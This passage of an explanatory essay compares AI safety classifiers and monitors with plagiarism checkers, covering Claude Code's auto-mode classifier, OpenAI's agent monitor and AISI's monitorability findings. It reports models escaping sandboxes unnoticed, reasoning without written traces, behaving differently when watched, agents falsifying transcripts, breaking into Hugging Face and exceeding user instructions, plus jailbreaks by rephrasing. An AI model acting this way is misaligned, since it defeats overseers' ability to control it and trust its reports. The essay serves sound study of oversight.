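Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier. Simple rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. They also allow edits inside the project folder, which the user can usually undo. The classifier checks every other action before it runs. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve a dangerous command.

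The classifier works in two stages. First it gives a one-word answer, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the same model considers the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. The table shows the error rates that Anthropic published at launch.

| | Innocent actions blocked (of 10,000 real ones) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real ones) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented ones) |
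|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the wrongful blocks but also lets through about 11% of the real dangerous actions that the first stage caught. With only 52 actions in the sample, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history.

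A wrongful block does little harm here. The agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. The system calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. But if errors are independent, a session with 200 checked actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block.

### People compared with the classifier

Anthropic has tested whether people read what they approve. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with Claude Code without telling them what the study measured. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a normal permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

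The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Still, the difference is very large, and the decline over a session is what you would expect from approval fatigue.

The testers' errors also overlapped with the classifier's. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Blocking a command whenever either the tester or the classifier objected would have raised recall only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

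Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety checks had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The classifier does much worse when it is unclear what the user has authorised. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test of 128 scenarios, with tasks such as deleting old branches of a project. Auto mode stopped 27 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's instructions (19%) and blocked 22 of 111 that did not (20%). It did no better than blocking one action in five at random.

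Part of the problem was coverage, as it was for the plagiarism checkers, because the simple rules allowed 51 of the 142 excessive actions before the classifier saw them. The classifier caught 27 of the remaining 91, or 30%. A language model did most of the labelling, and the test used an early version of auto mode. Anthropic later gave the classifier more information about the user's environment and reports that its miss rate on attacks by the safety firm Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were deliberately malicious, so the improvement may not help much with vague instructions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

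### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI uses a language model to monitor the work and written reasoning of the coding agents its staff use. In five months, the monitor screened tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. It raised none at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming.

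That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to investigate each one. Many came from employees who deliberately provoked bad behaviour to test the system. These test cases probably also help keep reviewers attentive, as Wolfe's practice sessions did.

The monitor's recall is much harder to judge. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice. The agents and the monitor may also share weaknesses, because OpenAI uses its own models for both. At the time of the report, the monitor checked actions only after the agents had taken them. A student's essay can be checked after it is submitted, but a later check can't stop an agent from sending out a password.

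A monitor also has to be running to catch anything. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report, in which the company says that the monitor it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach but was not running at the time. Nobody can check what it would have caught.

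### Harder to monitor

Monitoring models by reading what they write and do may be becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening. Some are weakening faster than expected by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before release.

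One of these properties is that models write down their reasoning, so a monitor can read it. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises AISI's tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working, including problems that AISI estimates would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. A monitor that reads written reasoning would have nothing to read when a model solves a problem this way.

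AISI also tested whether models could escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can do, without being noticed by a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%. The model refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complex actions. Claude Code's classifier also ignores the agent's reasoning, but it follows different rules, so the 45% figure doesn't apply to it.

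凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitors useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls oversight increasingly critical because developers can't guarantee that their models will behave as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

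Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has a similar concern. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that as models leave more of their thinking unwritten, developers may catch fewer problems by reading outputs and written reasoning. He thinks this makes it more urgent to improve and evaluate monitors that inspect activations. The probe in Anthropic's 2026 classifier inspects activations directly, but it looks for content about weapons, which is probably easier to define than an agent's intention to exceed its instructions.

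### Where the comparison with plagiarism checking fails

Rewording is a problem for both plagiarism checkers and safety classifiers, even though the classifiers' training data includes paraphrases. In the contest to break Anthropic's prototype, one of the two main successful strategies was to rephrase a harmful question so that it seemed innocent. Both kinds of system also have trouble because their targets are rare and their reviewers get tired. But safety classifiers' errors are harder to correct, a single miss can do more damage, and the systems they monitor may behave differently during a test.

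A safety classifier's errors are harder to correct than a plagiarism detector's because the classifier has no reference corpus. A plagiarism vendor can fix a miss by adding the missing source, and the change rarely affects other documents. Retraining a classifier to catch one kind of harmful answer may make it block harmless answers it used to allow. A user whose question the system refuses has no matching passage to dispute, like a student accused by an AI-writing detector. Agents' actions are easier to check because the user can read the blocked command.

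A university can tolerate missing one copied essay in ten. In the example with ten million exchanges, ten harmful ones get through, and each could have serious consequences. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will succeed.

Sharma and colleagues reply that building a weapon takes many steps. In their illustrative model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is only 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent, but an approach that works for one question may well work for the next, so the researchers concentrate on universal jailbreaks. The argument is also much weaker for agents, because a single command can delete a company's database.

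Output monitors are also harder to test than plagiarism detectors. Foltýnek and colleagues could plant copied passages in essays, knowing that the passages would stay the same whoever was looking. AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether a monitor is watching, according to 凤凰网. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or refuse a task it would otherwise carry out, so the test may not include the behaviour that is most important to catch. Models can also tamper with the record. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, according to Henry. Cases from real use, such as the 52 actions in Anthropic's first test, are therefore especially valuable, even though 52 is too few for a precise miss rate.
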